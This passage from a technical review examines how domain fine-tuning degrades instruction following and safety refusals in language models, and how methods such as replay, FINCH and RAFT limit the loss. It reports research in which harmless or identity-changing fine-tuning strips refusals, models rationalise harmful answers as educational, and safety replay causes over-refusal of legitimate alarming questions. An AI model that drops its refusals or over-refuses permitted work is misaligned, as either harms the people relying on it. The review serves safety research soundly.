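This also helps explain why Shi and colleagues found much larger losses on IFEval. They trained their models only on short factual answers, at ten times the learning rate, whereas the legal examples ranged from case analysis to summaries.

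The other two remedies limit how far the weights move. Thede and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and merged fine-tuned models with their originals in different proportions. A lower rank or a larger share of the original reduced the losses but also reduced the gains on legal tasks. Lowering the LoRA learning rate had the same effect. Five other merging methods, tried on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, made the trade-off slightly better or worse but did not remove it.

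Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with LoRA. Models trained with it lost an average of 13.7 points on five general tests, compared with 28.1 after full fine-tuning, but learned only a third as many new facts.

Both LoRA and merging limit useful changes as well as harmful ones, as merging did in the German medical models. This can still be worthwhile if the last part of the domain gain is small and would greatly weaken performance elsewhere. Applying DPO to a merged model recovered some of the lost legal performance while keeping part of the stability.

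### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same stage as they teach it to follow instructions, so domain training can weaken both. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, then tested them on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Both models complied more often than they had before fine-tuning.

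Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other things it is no longer trained on, or the new data may push it towards helpfulness, which conflicts with refusing. The second explanation resembles format specialization. In a dataset of discharge summaries, every answer complies with the request, so compliance is as uniform as length or language.

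Refusals may be especially vulnerable to SFT because they depend so much on how an answer begins. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites research indicating that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. SFT also trains the model on the first tokens of every example answer, and no answer in a hospital's data begins with a refusal.

CapTrack also tested whether models refuse unsafe requests. DPO did little harm on other measures, but it lowered Llama's refusal score by 7.1% and Qwen's by 1.1%. General training data weakened refusals more than legal data did. A hospital therefore cannot infer from good results on other measures that its model still refuses unsafe requests.

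Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much the loss of safety behaviour depends on the fine-tuning task. They first safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look alarming. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three harmless datasets and tested it on three sets of harmful requests. The model complied with 66.0% of these requests after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

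The figure for film reviews may be low because the model learned to reply with a one-word label, which can't contain harmful advice, rather than because it still refused. The high figures may overstate the risk for commercial models, whose safety training goes far beyond 10,000 examples.

### Methods for keeping refusals

Alssum and colleagues treated the problem as one of continual learning, where the goal is to train a network on one task after another without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. Safety was the first task and the new dataset was the second. They tested six existing methods, which differ in what they try to hold constant.

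DER (dark experience replay) stores some safety examples together with the scores $z$ that the original model gave to the possible next tokens. It then penalises any departure from those scores during the new training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, z)} \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's scores. The stored examples amounted to 5% of the new data, or 250 for the mathematics dataset.

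A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) also stores safety examples, but uses them to correct the direction of each training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps with the task makes refusals less likely. The method then replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}},$$

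which has a dot product of zero with $g_{\text{safe}}$. For a small enough step, the loss on the stored examples then stays about the same. This directly addresses the mechanism by which an unrelated batch of notes can damage a skill.

Refresh learning also replays safety examples, and adds a step that unlearns a little before each update. The other three methods need no stored examples while the model trains on the new task. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. LwF (learning without forgetting) keeps the model's internal representations of the new data close to the original model's. MagMax merges models after training, keeping the larger change from the base model for each weight.

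The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, and its score on the task it had trained for.

| Method | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful compliance after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
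| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |

The three methods that replay or otherwise use safety examples almost eliminated harmful compliance and lowered scores on these two tasks by no more than 3 points, though refresh learning lowered the score on film reviews by 8 points. EWC did worst, perhaps because the weights that matter for refusals also matter for programming. LwF may suit a hospital that has no safety data, since it needs only the original model and the hospital's own examples.

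Replaying refusals can make a model too cautious. Alssum and colleagues checked this only in models whose training data included some harmful examples. Of these, the models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked alarming, compared with at most 3% for LwF and about 1% for ordinary SFT. Hospital staff have good reasons to ask about overdoses, so a model that refused 16% of such questions could be hard to use there.

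### Safety training during pretraining

Another approach is to make refusals less dependent on the last stages of training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text. All of them then received instruction tuning that included refusals, after which they refused most harmful requests. The differences appeared once the researchers had fine-tuned the models on school mathematics:

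| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why certain acts are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags marking harmful passages | about 8% |

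Filtering out harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Adding explanations and refusals worked better than filtering.

The tags work with a search procedure that steers the model's output away from text likely to carry them. Li and colleagues point out that the tags are much less effective without this procedure, so a hospital would need both. Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the method increases unnecessary refusals. They mention a modest increase in their introduction but found none when they tested harmless requests.

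Li and colleagues give a different explanation for why filtering falls short. They invented facts about which compounds cause which health effects and trained small models on them from scratch. A request counted as harmful if it sought a compound that would hurt someone. Even with all such material removed, the models could work out the answers from ordinary facts about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the filtered model complied with 43.2% of harmful requests. Removing every mention of a dangerous side effect brought compliance close to zero, but it also removed knowledge that any medical model needs, and accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

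Their alternative is to insert a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text. The model learns to write these verdicts as it generates text, and to stop after an unsafe one. In the artificial world, this reduced harmful compliance after fine-tuning to 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on legitimate questions. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on real web text, harmful compliance after mathematics training was practically zero.

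That last result depends on two steps by the model's provider, which mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the new data and changed the prompt format so that each answer began with a verdict. Without these steps, harmful compliance rose to 20.75%. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own machines would have to take both steps itself.

Li and colleagues also trained a version that learned to write verdicts only during instruction tuning. With the provider's two measures in place, this version too withstood fine-tuning on harmless data, so the comparison does not show that a model needs verdicts in its pretraining text to withstand such fine-tuning.

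## Whether instruction following is erased or suppressed

SmolLM3 lost most of its IFEval score after training on short biomedical answers. Training may have erased the model's ability to follow instructions, so that the weights no longer encode how to write in lower case or keep to a word limit. Or it may have suppressed the ability, so that the weights still encode it but the model rarely uses it.

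If fine-tuning suppressed the model's ability to follow instructions, a better prompt or a small change to the model's activations should bring it back without retraining. A little retraining should also restore far more of the ability than the retraining examples could have taught by themselves. If fine-tuning erased the ability, no prompt will help, and the model will need about as many examples as a model that never had it.

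### Inferring the task before performing it

The best-known argument for suppression comes from Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). In their account, a model first infers which task a prompt calls for and then performs that task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same idea. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a set of possible tasks $t$,

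$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

Suppression changes the first factor, the probability that the model infers task $t$, while erasure changes the second, how the model answers if it infers $t$.

Suppose a doctor asks our hospital's adapted model for a letter to a patient in at most 100 words. In this simplified example, the model can infer only two tasks, either following the request as worded or writing a discharge summary. If it infers that the task is to write a discharge summary, it stays within the limit 2% of the time.

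| Model and prompt | Infers "follow the request" | Keeps the limit if it does | Keeps the limit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 90% | 85.6% |
| Adapted, ability suppressed | 20% | 90% | 19.6% |
| The same, reworded prompt | 80% | 90% | 72.4% |
| Adapted, ability erased | 95% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| The same, reworded prompt | 99% | 20.5% | 20.3% |

A fine-tuned model that has lost instruction following and one that only suppresses it look the same until a user rewords the request. Kotha and colleagues used this idea to test fine-tuned models. They changed prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data, and capabilities that had seemed lost came back. If rewording doesn't restore a capability, that is weaker evidence that it was erased, because the new wording may not have changed which task the model inferred.

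Some fine-tuned models seem to infer the wrong task. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals. One of them gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". When a prompt had nothing to do with food, the original models recognised this 98.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned models.

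Other researchers measured the difference that narrow fine-tuning made to a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text. When they added this difference to the activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning had evidently biased the model towards the new task even on unrelated text.

The account's weakness is that it doesn't define a task. When asked for a letter about voting in lower case, SmolLM3 replied with a single ordinary sentence, which was on topic but not in the requested format. One could say the model inferred a different task ("reply briefly"), but almost any failure can be redescribed this way, so the account needs a way to find the task inside the model.

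### Instruction vectors

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same group as the function vector study, tested knowledge and instruction following separately in an earlier paper, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*. To test knowledge, they checked whether Llama 2 7B Chat preferred "Tokyo" as the continuation of a sentence about Japan's capital. To test instruction following, they asked it to pick the number of the right answer from a list. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on six tasks in turn, including meeting summaries, code and science questions. Average accuracy on general tests fell by 10.2 points in the instruction-following form but rose by 1.9 points in the knowledge form.

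They extracted an "instruction vector" for each task in three steps:

1. They gave the model ten solved examples and a new question, and recorded the average output of every attention head (one of the units that move information between words) on questions it answered correctly.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model fail. They then replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
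3. They added up the average outputs $\bar{a}_h$ of the ten heads with the largest effects, a set $S$:

$$\theta_c = \sum_{h \in S} \bar{a}_h.$$

Adding $\theta_c$ to the activations at one layer makes the model behave as if it had seen the examples. In the original model, this kind of intervention raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 24% to 68%. Removing the representations from a model that was doing well lowered its accuracy from 52% to 0%.

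Fine-tuning changed the vectors only slightly, even where performance fell sharply. After the six tasks, accuracy on the common-sense questions was 3%, or 15% with ten solved examples in the prompt. Adding the original model's vector raised accuracy to 49%, and adding one extracted from the fine-tuned model raised it to 47%. The second result is more informative because nothing in that vector came from the original model.

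This is good evidence that fine-tuning suppressed an ability, but the ability is fairly simple. The questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. The model scored 3%, probably because it had stopped answering in the required form. Choosing an option is much easier than keeping to a word limit throughout a letter. Jiang and colleagues tested only one model, and they used LoRA, which makes an old ability more likely to survive.

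The 2025 study covered four models, again mostly fine-tuned with LoRA. In one set of experiments, adding the original vector raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a text, by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1, as one would expect if the new task was interfering with the old one. Jiang and colleagues tried adding vectors at five layers and reported the best result, so the 7.3-point gain is somewhat overstated.

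They also saw abilities return unprompted. Llama 2's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original level after two tasks, then rose to 122% after two more. An erased ability should not return unless the later tasks happened to teach it again.

Adding solved examples to the prompt made fine-tuned models perform worse, though examples should make the task clearer. This casts doubt on the idea that a clearer prompt restores what fine-tuning suppressed. Training Llama 2 7B on classification tasks lowered its HellaSwag score from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five, which is about the level of guessing. Jiang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had distorted how the model infers a task from examples, which would still be a change in $p(t \mid x)$. The model could equally have lost the ability to learn from examples. Either way, a hospital can't rely on putting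 sample answers in the prompt. Llama 3 had a similar problem after its news training, when it often failed to copy the format of five solved problems.

### What changes in the weights and activations

The vectors above are patterns of activation. Tanwar and colleagues looked at the weights of medical models instead. They define a tuning vector $\mathcal{T}$ as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, the same subtraction as for the instruction residual. To see whether $\mathcal{T}$ strengthens directions the model already used or adds new ones, they measured its alignment with each original weight matrix:

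$$\text{SSA} = \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^{\top} \mathcal{T} \rVert}{\lVert \mathcal{T} \rVert},$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the matrix's $k$ strongest output directions. A value of 1 means that the change lies entirely within those directions. In a medical model built on Llama 3, alignment was between 0.75 and 0.97 in the attention layers, but only 0.28 in the two matrices that decide which features the feed-forward layers activate.

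Tanwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds most of its new directions to the feed-forward layers. That would fit the suppression hypothesis, since new directions can coexist with old ones. But the shapes of the matrices probably explain part of the contrast. In Llama 3 8B, two feed-forward matrices have 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so their existing directions span at most 29% of the space in which a change could lie, and even a random change would score low there.

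When told to put its reasoning between specific markers, MediPhi did so in 39.5% of answers. Subtracting its tuning vector raised this to 62.0%, but by definition that subtraction restores the starting model, the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5. The result therefore shows that medical training weakened one kind of instruction following, but it can't show whether MediPhi still had the ability.

Comparisons of activations have the same limitation. One study compared base, instruction-tuned and domain models in law and medicine, and found that domain training consistently shifted the activations, by amounts that varied between models. A large shift doesn't necessarily mean that much information was lost. If every activation moves by the same amount in the same direction, the differences between them stay the same, and the information they carry may remain.

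### Fast suppression and slow loss

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found roughly this for facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people. The model's recall of older facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly and permanently.

The researchers then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This largely eliminated the collapse, leaving only the slow decline, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of it. So a model can fail to recall information for a whole training run without having lost it.

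The slow decline, by contrast, came from changes specific to each fact, which no shared correction could undo. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar sequence in small models trained on an artificial grammar. After pretraining, the researchers removed half the grammar's rules from the data and continued training. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the deleted rules, but they still interpreted such sequences correctly when given them as input. That ability faded too, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

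The number of steps before each change depended on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{suppressed}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{lost}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the underlying representation to random noise in the weight updates, which accumulates after the behaviour has changed. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to change the behaviour but quadruples the number before the representation is lost. They report the same two stages in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one, though nobody has measured them for instruction following. If the same holds for a hospital's model, fine-tuning it at a lower learning rate should do less lasting damage, provided it learns the notes equally well.

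Some damage seems to be lasting from the start. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to the output embeddings (the vectors used to score each possible next token) of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. A hospital's notes, for example, may contain very few of the tokens a model needs for code, tables or other languages. Changing an optimiser setting during training prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting, but editing those output embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%.

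### Recovery or relearning

The other common evidence for suppression is that forgotten abilities return quickly with retraining. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals raised the rate to about 99%. Ten examples seem unlikely to replace a developer's entire safety training. But refusing is easy to teach, and a model that refused everything would also have scored well.

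Their experiment with facts is better designed. A small model learned facts about 100,000 invented people and practised answering questions about them. It then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After brief retraining on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even when this retraining followed the full training on new people, accuracy on the other half recovered to 96%. Since the retraining contained none of the tested facts, the model must have kept them.

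This is harder to do for instruction following. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model know another's, but practice at writing in lower case might well teach it to respect word limits. So if a model recovers on instructions that the retraining left out, it could still be relearning them. The same doubt applies to the recovery that Thede and colleagues saw when they applied DPO after SFT.

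Several other repairs, including adding an instruction residual, supply the ability from outside, so they could work equally well on a model that had lost it entirely. Tang and colleagues raised IFEval scores from 52.7 to 69.8 in models tuned for mathematics by letting the original model write the final answer, using the tuned model's answer as a guide. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small extra network that brought fine-tuned models back to 93.4% of their base models' average general score. They had trained such networks on labelled general examples, so the networks may have contributed the missing skills themselves.

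A control model would settle the matter. Researchers could take an adapted model that started from an instruction-tuned one and a second model that started from the corresponding base model and trained on the same notes. They would briefly retrain both on the same few kinds of instruction, such as word limits, and test them on other kinds, such as required endings. If $A$ is each model's score on the instructions it did not practise, the share of the ability that survived is roughly

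$$\frac{A_{\text{adapted}} - A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{control}}}.$$

With scores of 66 for the adapted model, 30 for the control and 70 for the original, the adapted model beats the control by 36 points and the original beats it by 40. About 90% of the instruction-following ability that seemed lost was therefore suppressed rather than erased. If the adapted model scored no better than the control, all of its instruction-following ability would have come from the retraining.

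Jindal and colleagues' two versions of Llama 3 would suit this test because both were trained on the same news articles. A recent base model would be a worse control because its pretraining may already have included instructions.

### Why it matters for the remedy

If fine-tuning only suppressed a model's ability to follow instructions, a hospital using the model can repair it afterwards with little effort by rewording its prompts, retraining on a small set of varied instructions, or reducing the strength of the domain training. If fine-tuning erased the ability, the hospital has to restore it from the original weights or teach it again, and would have done better to protect it during training.

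The evidence suggests that a short SFT run suppresses instruction following rather than erases it, especially with LoRA. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens leaves more time for gradual erasure, so it would be unwise to rely on restoring instruction following afterward.

A drawback of suppression is that behaviour a developer wanted to remove can survive in the same way. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested methods designed to delete knowledge from a model. When these methods left the model's other abilities intact, it recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the supposedly deleted information. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to stop giving dangerous advice of some kind should therefore assume that the model can still give it.

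## Limiting the loss during and after supervised fine-tuning

A hospital can protect instruction following during fine-tuning by changing the size of the training steps, the answers it trains on, or how far the weights may move. If someone else has already fine-tuned the model, the hospital can use the original model alongside it to answer questions. In CapTrack's tests, lower LoRA ranks and model merging reduced the losses but also gave up some of the domain gain, so a method has to be judged on both the loss it prevents and the domain gain it keeps.

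### Smaller training steps

The simplest change is to lower the learning rate, which Lin and colleagues recommended in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They also recommended TALR, a method that reduces the influence of tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, TALR multiplies that token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss. Low-probability tokens have the largest gradients, so they would otherwise change the weights most.

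The drawback is that unlikely tokens are often the ones the model needs to learn, such as the name of a new drug. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a method called FINCH, which leaves the loss alone and adjusts the learning rate at every step. For a batch with loss $L$, the rule is

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}},$$

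where $\kappa$ is a constant that the user chooses. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice as much. In practice they use a running average of the loss and cap the learning rate.

The square root comes from the gradient argument. The effect of one training step on an old answer depends on the dot product of the new batch's gradient and the old answer's, which cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Prashant and colleagues assume that the old answer's gradient has a limited length, and they show that the length of the new batch's gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. The increase in loss on old tasks in one step is therefore at most

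$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L.$$

FINCH's rule keeps $\eta\sqrt{L}$ equal to $\kappa$, so the limit is the same at every step. With a constant learning rate, the limit is highest at the start, when the model fits the new data worst. Palit and colleagues saw recall of older facts collapse at this same stage.

The bound motivates the rule but guarantees little, because its constants are unknown and could be very large, and the total damage it permits grows with the number of steps. The bound is also loose for very unlikely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles and FINCH cuts the learning rate by 29%, although the gradient on that token's score hardly changes.

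The experiments are more persuasive. In one, Prashant and colleagues taught two models facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors and the change in IFEval score.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, new facts | Qwen3 4B, IFEval | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.4 | 83.3% | −21.7 |
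| Small learning rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | 69.5% | −6.2 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −4.5 | 63.3% | −12.3 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.1 | 82.0% | −15.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.5 | 84.3% | 0.0 |

A small learning rate protected instruction following fairly well, but the models learned only about half as much. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off on other tasks, and training for more passes did not make up the difference. Lin and colleagues' advice may work better for tasks the model can nearly do already than for new facts.

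Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% across two models and three kinds of training data. They added up the average changes on four general tests, which gave a loss of 61.9 points for ordinary SFT and 3.9 for FINCH. Gains on some tests offset losses on others in this total, and Llama 3 still lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag with FINCH. The researchers also picked each competing method's checkpoint by its score on the new task alone, which favours heavy training. A hospital that also considered general ability when choosing a checkpoint might lose less with ordinary SFT than these figures suggest.

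With FINCH, Qwen3's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions still fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 after ordinary SFT. But its stated confidence became a much worse guide to whether its answers were right, as its error score rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after ordinary SFT. Doctors who rely on a model's stated confidence would need to recheck its reliability after fine-tuning.

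### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found an exception to the usual pattern that less training means less forgetting. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3 14B was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its IFEval score was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training. Its answers grew very long early in training, then shortened as its scores recovered.

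Repeating examples affected the results, as did the number of steps. With 640 steps in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave an IFEval score of 63.4%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 59.8%. But 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

This result is only limited reassurance for a hospital that starts with an assistant. Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had no separate instruction tuning to lose, and trained them on answers written by an instruction-tuned model, so some of the rise in IFEval may be new learning. Another model, InternLM2.5 20B, did not recover its starting score of 51.1% and ended at 46.9%. Training improved reasoning but also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes.

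The choice of training answers made more difference than the extra passes. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on only the final worked solutions, without the long reasoning, it reached 71.7% on IFEval. It scored 52.8% after training on NuminaMath, a public collection of lower-quality mathematics solutions. All of this data was about mathematics, so the subject cannot explain the 19-point gap.

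### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes examples of what the model could already do into the new data. If a share $\rho$ of the training examples comes from earlier data, the loss becomes

$$L = (1 - \rho)\,L_{\text{domain}} + \rho\,L_{\text{earlier}}.$$

With replay, any decline on the earlier examples raises the loss, so later training steps correct it. Replay worked well for refusals in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.

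The method is harder to apply to a model's other abilities. Prashant and colleagues point out that developers keep some or all of the pretraining data for most modern models private. A hospital that starts from a model such as OLMo can replay the original instruction data, which is public. Otherwise it has to use a substitute, and public instructions may differ in style from the developer's. Half of CapTrack's legal training data was general, yet the models' performance still fell. The right proportion is also uncertain. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *RAFT* that replay is sensitive to how much earlier data goes into the mixture.

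If the original general examples are private, the hospital can have the starting model answer a set of public requests before fine-tuning, then mix those answers into the training data. The answers show the behaviour the hospital wants to keep, but they also contain the starting model's mistakes, so this kind of replay could preserve those mistakes.

### Training on the model's own answers

The starting model can also help to write the domain examples. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training four Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

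- SFT on answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.
- SFT on the starting model's own answers, collected once before training.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new answers during training and receives a reward of 1 for each correct one.

For the two SFT versions, the researchers kept only correct answers. They trained models to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the tasks they had not been trained for, including refusals. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the trained task without noticeable losses on the others. Both kinds of SFT caused larger losses, although SFT on the larger model's answers taught instruction following better than reinforcement learning did.

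The difference lies in which answers have influence. In SFT, an answer $y$ counts in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset, however unlikely the model finds it. In reinforcement learning with reward $r(y)$, the gradient is

$$\sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

so an answer counts in proportion to how often the current model produces it. This is called on-policy training, because the training answers come from the model (the "policy") as it currently stands. An answer that the model would almost never give has almost no influence, even if it is correct.

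Suppose the hospital's model has three ways of answering a question. It gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a correct answer in its own style 39% of the time, and a correct answer in the hospital's clipped style 1% of the time. If $P_0$ is the starting model, reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from it aims for

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

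where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is small, the wrong answer disappears and the two correct ones keep their old proportions, at 97.5% and 2.5%. SFT on the hospital's summaries instead pushes the model towards always using the clipped style. A standard measure of the distance from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.9$ in the first case and $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ in the second. No model that always answers this question correctly can be closer to the original than the first one.

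If the hospital wants the clipped style, on-policy training that rewards only correctness will barely teach it. This training also fails when the model never produces the right answer, for example because the drug wasn't in its training data, since every reward is then zero and the model learns nothing.

### Why old samples are not enough

Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the starting model's own correct answers was less safe than the argument above would suggest, even though those answers already have the right proportions. One likely reason is that the model changes during training while the stored answers do not, so repeated passes push it towards the particular answers in the sample. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced the forgetting, and it takes less computation than generating new ones at every step.

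Chen and colleagues also tested whether the penalty for moving away from the starting model explained their result. Removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. In CapTrack, Thede and colleagues had attributed DPO's small losses to its frozen reference model. Chen and colleagues' result shows that a model can avoid forgetting without such a reference, but it doesn't refute that explanation, because DPO trained on fixed answers.

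Chen and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to help explain when on-policy training works, representing old knowledge as one peak in a distribution and the new task as another. SFT draws its samples from the target distribution, while on-policy training draws them from the model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When the simulated model had only one peak, it lost slightly more of its overlap with the old peak under on-policy training (0.70) than under SFT (0.64). When it had a separate second peak that could move, it lost 0.12 under SFT, and on-policy training left the old peak almost intact. Real language models can do many things, so the second case seems closer to them, but a simulation with two peaks can't establish that.

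Models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning show the same pattern. Tang and colleagues compared 11 of them with the models they were trained from, and the average IFEval score went from 42.8 to 42.6. The starting models were weak at following instructions, with scores of 37 and 59, so their scores had less room to fall than a good assistant's would.

### Self-distillation and RAFT

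Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers automatically, but for some tasks, such as writing a discharge summary, a program cannot check whether the answer is right. Self-distillation does not need such a check because it uses a copy of the model as the teacher. In the version Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher supplies the training signal on answers that the current model writes.

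RAFT combines this idea with ordinary SFT. The original model first rewrites each reference answer in its own words. If the rewritten answer is close enough in meaning, another model merges the two versions, and several judging models choose the best of several attempts. Training then uses two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the merged answers. For the second term, the model being trained generates its own answer, and the original model, which has the merged answer in its context, computes probabilities for each next token. This term penalises differences between the two models' probabilities. RAFT adjusts $\lambda$ continually to keep both terms about the same size.

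Li and colleagues tested RAFT on three small models, using about 2,000 question-answer pairs from each of five fields, including law and science. The table shows averages over the fields. "On-policy only" is a simpler method that compares the two models' probabilities without showing the teacher the answer.

| Model and test | Original | Ordinary SFT | On-policy only | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
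| SmolLM3 3B, domain questions | 10.6 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B, IFEval | 31.2 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, domain questions | 7.3 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 51.2 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 51.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, domain questions | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, IFEval | 55.5 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.9 |

RAFT improved on ordinary SFT in every row, but most of the evidence on instruction following comes from SmolLM3, because the other two models lost little to ordinary SFT. Even SmolLM3's IFEval score before fine-tuning, 31.2%, is doubtful. Shi and colleagues measured 71% for the same model, so the two studies must have prompted or scored it very differently. The domain tests were also small. Scores on the science questions move in steps of about 1.6 points, which implies about 60 questions.

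Most of RAFT's benefit came from training on the model's own answers. In science, SFT on the merged data raised SmolLM3's IFEval score from 23.5 to 27.2, and adding the second loss raised it to 32.7. But the simpler on-policy method left Llama with a lower IFEval score than ordinary SFT did. Training on a model's own answers evidently doesn't guarantee that it will keep following instructions well, and the training signal on those answers also matters.

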